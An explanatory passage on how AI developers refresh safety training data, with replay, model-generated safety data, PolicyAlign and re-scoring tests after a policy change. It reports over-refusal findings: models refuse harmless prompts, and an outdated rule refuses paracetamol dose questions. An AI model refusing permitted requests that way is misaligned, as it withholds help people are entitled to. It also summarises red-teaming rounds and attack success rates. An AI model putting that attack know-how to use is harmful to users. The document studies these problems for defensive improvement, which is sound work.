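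Some examples are better retired than rewritten, such as one that refers users to a closed helpline and whose prompt has no other value. When the team corrects a demonstration, it must also correct the same mistake in preference pairs and in the grading model's instructions. Old pairs may still mark an outdated refusal as better, and the instructions may still contain the clause behind it. If the team misses these, reinforcement learning could undo the new demonstrations.

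The developer then mixes the corrected examples with the rest of its safety and general data and retrains. Testing should cover the new behaviour, related behaviour that should stay the same (refusing to change a prescription, noticing a crisis) and unrelated skills. These tests need many prompts, because a rise from two failures to four on 100 prompts could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4% takes more than 1,000 prompts for each model.

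### Repeated collection since 2019

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues ran an early version of this loop at Facebook, described in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019). They trained a classifier, not a chatbot, to detect offensive messages, using Wikipedia discussion comments. They then asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that the classifier would mark as safe. After collecting 1,000 such messages, they retrained the classifier on the old and new data and had crowdworkers try again. From the second round on, an offensive message counted only if both the original classifier and the latest one marked it as safe.

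Workers could score up to five points, with two attempts at each. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Profanity also became less common. It appeared in about 18% of offensive messages that people wrote without a classifier to beat, 2.6% of those in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third. Workers turned to figurative language, negation and remarks that required knowledge of the world.

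The falling scores apply only to single messages. When Dinan and colleagues showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply, the average score rose back to 2.89 against the best classifier so far. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless on its own but offensive as a reply to "Should I hurt myself?" Three rounds of fixing had made the classifier better at catching offensive single messages, but hadn't covered replies whose meaning depends on the conversation.

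Bai and colleagues moved to a weekly cycle, which they continued for about five weeks. Each week, they trained the best assistant they could, let crowdworkers talk to it and compare its responses, added these comparisons to the existing ones, and trained new reward models and assistants on the mixture. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied, so they had workers talk to several versions at once to keep the data diverse.

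They also tested whether fresh data help. They trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons from the start of the project and another on the same number drawn equally from three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant, so the benefit didn't come just from having more data. But this test concerned only helpfulness, and the five weeks of weekly collection produced 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-teaming data. The study is good evidence for refreshing data in general, but it provides very little evidence about refreshing safety data.

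For Llama 2, Meta collected preference judgements on helpfulness and safety in weekly batches and used them to train five successive versions with reinforcement learning. Meta warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it isn't trained on responses from the newest chat model, so it gathered new comparisons before each version. This weekly cycle refreshed the judgements but not the demonstrations people had written.

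Meta's red teamers also measured how many prompts per person per hour drew a violating response. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. On average, each new version resisted 90% of the attacks that had succeeded in earlier exercises. The 90% figure is weak evidence because Meta also used data from these exercises for training. The hourly rate is stronger evidence because red teamers were free to invent new attacks. Still, Dinan and colleagues' experience suggests that the rate could rise again with a new format.

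In 2024, Microsoft described a similar loop for its Phi-3 family of small models and called it a "break-fix" cycle. Microsoft alternated data curation and safety training with benchmarks and red teaming.

Current developers say much less about timing. System cards, the safety documents that companies publish with their models, mostly report how the finished model performed, and those from 2026 don't seem to state how often the company refreshes its safety data. OpenAI's mental health update to GPT-5 replaced a seven-week-old version, which shows how quickly a company can act on one subject but not how often it reviews the others.

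### Forgetting and replay

A developer that wants to change one behaviour could save time by fine-tuning the finished model on the new examples alone, but the model may forget other things. Training on one prompt can change the model's answers to others, which is also how refusals spread to harmless requests. If old and new examples require opposite changes to the parameters, lowering the loss on the new examples raises the loss on the old ones, and training on new data alone does nothing to correct this. When the forgetting is severe, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

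When Meta trained the third version of Llama 2 only on samples from the second, the model became worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions and reports that this solved the problem, but it gives no figures.

Replay, as this remedy is known, mixes old examples into the new training. If they make up a share $r$ of the mixture, the model minimises

$$L_{new}(\theta) + \lambda L_{old}(\theta), \qquad \lambda = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

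so a mixture with 10% old data gives the old loss about a ninth of the weight of the new one.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared replay with other ways to keep a model safe after a company lets customers fine-tune it. They first trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 safety examples from WildJailbreak, a public and largely model-written dataset. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned the model on mathematics, film reviews or code.

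Three of the methods show the main options. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much each parameter matters for safety and penalises changes to the important ones. Learning without forgetting (LwF) needs no old examples. It penalises the model when its internal representation of the *new* data moves away from that of the safe model. Dark experience replay (DER) stores some old safety examples along with $z$, the scores that the safe model gave to each possible token, and minimises

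$$L_{new}(\theta) + \lambda\, E\big[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2\big]$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the current model's scores. Stored scores carry more information than the text of a refusal, because they also include how likely the safe model considered every alternative word.

| Method | Attack success after mathematics | After film reviews | After code | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
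| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% |

Replay clearly worked best of the three, though it slightly reduced performance in mathematics. DER used one safety example for every 20 of the customer's. When a tenth of the customer's data was deliberately harmful, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against the DER model and 5.8% of the time when Alssum and colleagues mixed in safety examples without stored scores. Cutting the stored examples from 250 to 50 raised the DER model's rate of successful attacks only to 3.5%.

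DER also increased over-refusal. In the same setting, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0% for LwF. But LwF's attack success rate rose to 55.6% when the harmful share of the customer's data doubled, which weakens the case for choosing it for its lower refusal rate.

These methods have a drawback in a refresh that doesn't arise with a customer's mathematics data. Alssum and colleagues wanted to keep all of the old safety behaviour, but a developer that has changed its policy wants to remove part of it. DER would preserve the refusal to give a packet dose if any of the 60 outdated examples were in its store. A team should correct or remove such examples before replaying anything, and recompute the stored scores for those it corrects.

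### Choosing which safety examples to include

Replaying every safety example is slow and can worsen over-refusal, so a team may want only the most useful ones. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested ways of choosing them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary Alpaca examples and added between 50 and 1,000 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples, which GPT-3.5 had written.

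The team sorted the safety examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. Not all of the examples were good. In one, the user asks for research on Kentucky's laws on store robberies, and the response is that robbery is illegal and the user should find a legal way to make a living. In preliminary trials, refusals of harmful requests improved safety most, so the team's main method selected only these, in equal numbers from each category of harm.

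A reward model scored the fine-tuned models' responses from 0 (harmless) to 4. The average score was 2.37 with no safety data, 1.48 with 150 random safety examples and 1.19 with 150 carefully selected ones. With 1,000 examples, the average was 0.57 for random selection and 0.53 for careful selection, so careful selection helps mainly when there are few examples. Pham and colleagues also found that over-refusal grew with the number of examples.

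The abstract reports a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% more training data, but the result matching that reduction used 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000. Despite its title, the paper also gives no harm score from before fine-tuning, so its experiments show which examples make a fine-tuned model safer, but not how much safety the model had lost.

### Replay without the original data

Someone who adapts an open model usually can't replay its safety data, because most developers don't release them. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the model write a substitute. Their method has five steps:

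1. The model writes requests on safety topics.
2. Software removes near-duplicates, requests that are off the subject, and text that is unusually predictable or garbled.
3. The same model answers the requests that remain.
4. A safety classifier flags unsafe answers, and the team replaces them with safe ones.
5. The new examples make up 10% of the data for the next round of fine-tuning, with equal numbers of rewritten and original answers where possible.

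GR-SAP was tested by fine-tuning four models on five tasks and measuring the share of harmful responses on four sets of safety prompts. For Llama 3 8B, the average was 6.28% after fine-tuning with no safety data and 0.58% with GR-SAP. The average was also lower with GR-SAP for the other three models: 0.50% instead of 0.95% for OLMo 2, 10.70% instead of 16.41% for Qwen2.5, and 13.68% instead of 45.54% for Mistral. Accuracy on the tasks usually changed by less than a percentage point, although Mistral's score on a test of pronouns fell from 82% to 73%.

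OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models whose original safety data are public. Replaying those data gave a rate of 0.60%, so the substitute worked about as well as the original data. But the model already produced hardly any harmful responses, so it is an easy case.

The Llama 3 results show where the improvement came from.

| Safety data in the mixture | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| None | 6.28% |
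| BeaverTails, a public dataset | 31.60% |
| Aegis, another public dataset | 3.62% |
| The model's own answers, unprocessed | 5.91% |
| The same, with requests filtered | 5.99% |
| The same, with unsafe answers also removed | 4.99% |
| The same, with unsafe answers rewritten instead | 0.58% |

Replaying the model's own behaviour achieved very little. Nearly all of the benefit came from rewriting the answers it had got wrong, which is new safety training rather than replay. In one example, Llama 3 agreed to describe a murder scene in vivid detail for a crime novel. The team treated this as an error to be corrected, though another developer's policy might allow it. The fine-tuned models could also become safer than they were at the start. On one safety test, Llama 3 gave harmful responses 10.5% of the time before fine-tuning on mathematics, about 23% after ordinary fine-tuning, and less than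 1% after fine-tuning with GR-SAP.

More safety data didn't always help. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of safety data from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's rate on that test rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. They attribute this to noise in the generated data. Another possibility is that the rewritten answers ran out, so the extra examples mostly repeated what the model already did. Fang and colleagues measured harmful responses and task accuracy but not over-refusal, which matters for a method that teaches a model to refuse requests it used to accept.

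A developer refreshing its data for a new policy should be especially careful with self-generated examples. The outdated model would write a question about the dose on a packet and then refuse to answer it, and the refusal would pass the safety check because it is harmless. The classifier in step 4 would need to check whether answers follow the new policy as well as whether they are harmful.

### Training from the policy text

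Rewriting 60 responses takes a few days, but a developer may have to wait for thousands of examples before training a model on a new subject such as OpenClaw. In June 2026, Wu and colleagues from Alibaba and two research institutions published PolicyAlign, a method that avoids this wait. It needs a policy and some prompts but no demonstrated responses.

A strong model, such as GPT-5.4, reads the policy $C$ and writes requests that would violate it. The team then uses two copies of the model it wants to train. The teacher sees the policy and the request, while the student sees only the request. To find the most useful requests, the team compares how readily the student would produce its own response, $y_S$, and the teacher's, $y_T$:

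$$s(x) = \bar{\ell}(y_S \mid x) - \bar{\ell}(y_T \mid x)$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability per token under the student. A high score means the policy greatly changes the model's behaviour, so the request is worth training on.

The student then writes a response to each selected request. At every token, training moves the student's probabilities closer to those the teacher would give after the same words:

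$$\sum_t D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{ref}(\cdot \mid x, C, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)$$

The divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. This method corrects the student's own text, including any point where its answer starts to go wrong, whereas deliberative alignment trains a model on text written in advance.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B with a general safety policy based on US government guidance. Attack success is the average over four tests, and general ability is the average score on three tests of knowledge, science and mathematics.

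| Method | Attack success | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8 |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9 |
| Fine-tuning on model-written demonstrations | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0 |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6 |

PolicyAlign was only slightly safer than fine-tuning on demonstrations, and on one test of disguised attacks the demonstrations did better for two of the three main models. Its main advantage was that it caused less damage elsewhere. Training took about ten hours on a single GPU for a model of this size. Selecting requests by their scores instead of at random raised the share of attacks that the model resisted on the disguised-attack test from 74% to 88%.

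Wu and colleagues also tried professional codes for medicine, law and finance. On a five-point scale of harm, the average score for responses to risky legal requests fell from 3.94 to 2.08, though the average answer remained somewhat harmful. The model still answered 98.5% of harmless legal requests.

A model wrote the demonstrations in this comparison, so the results don't show how PolicyAlign compares with human-written demonstrations. They may also have been a weak baseline. If they covered only harmful requests, as PolicyAlign's own prompts do, the over-refusal is unsurprising, because a developer would normally add borderline and general examples to prevent it.

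A more important limit is that Wu and colleagues taught each model one policy and never replaced it. They leave policy versions and conflicts between overlapping rules to future work. PolicyAlign also generates only requests that violate the policy. This suits a new prohibition, but the paracetamol clause relaxes a rule, so the generated requests would never include the ordinary question that the model should now answer. A developer could fix this by also generating newly permitted requests. The same score could then help annotators, because a high value marks a request on which the current model departs from the new policy.

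The method also assumes that the policy is clear, and Wu and colleagues lightly rewrote the official documents into instructions. Where the policy has a gap, the teacher will respond as the old model would have, with no annotator to notice the problem. They tested the method only on single text messages, not long conversations.

### Comparing models when the tests change

A developer that refreshes its data usually has to refresh its tests too, because old tests miss new problems and may have leaked into the training data. This makes it hard to tell whether the model has improved. Results from Dinan and colleagues show why. The scores below are F1 scores for detecting offensive messages, which fall when a classifier misses offensive messages or flags harmless ones. A perfect classifier would score 100.

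| Test | Original classifier | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Round 1 attacks | 0 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |

On all three sets of attacks together, the score rose from 40.6 to 67.6. Each new classifier scored lower on the latest attacks (71.8, then 64.4, then 59.9) because the attacks were getting harder. If the team had reported only those scores, the classifiers would have seemed to be getting worse. Results on the Wikipedia comments alone would have shown a small but real loss of the original skill.

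The zeros, by contrast, make the current classifier look worse than it is. Workers kept only messages that it had missed, so it was bound to score zero on them, and any replacement would look like a great improvement. OpenAI's mental health tests have a milder form of the same bias because OpenAI built them around its existing models' failures.

Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on data from all three stages of their project. It correctly predicted which of two responses people chose in 74% of comparisons from the earliest stage, 70% from the middle stage and 67% from the latest. Accuracy was lower on later comparisons because the assistants had improved, which made the two responses harder to tell apart.

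The simplest safeguard is to run the old and new models on both the old and new tests. If the new test includes requests that were chosen because the old model failed on them, the developer also needs a random sample of all recent requests. The same annotators should judge both models' responses at the same time, in random order, so that any change in their standards affects both models equally.

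A policy change also changes the correct answers on the old test. Suppose 40 of 500 medical test prompts ask for a packet dose, and the answer key still counts a refusal as correct. A model that has learned the new clause perfectly would lose eight percentage points. The developer should correct the key and then rescore both the old and new models, because the old model's published result no longer measures how well it follows the policy.
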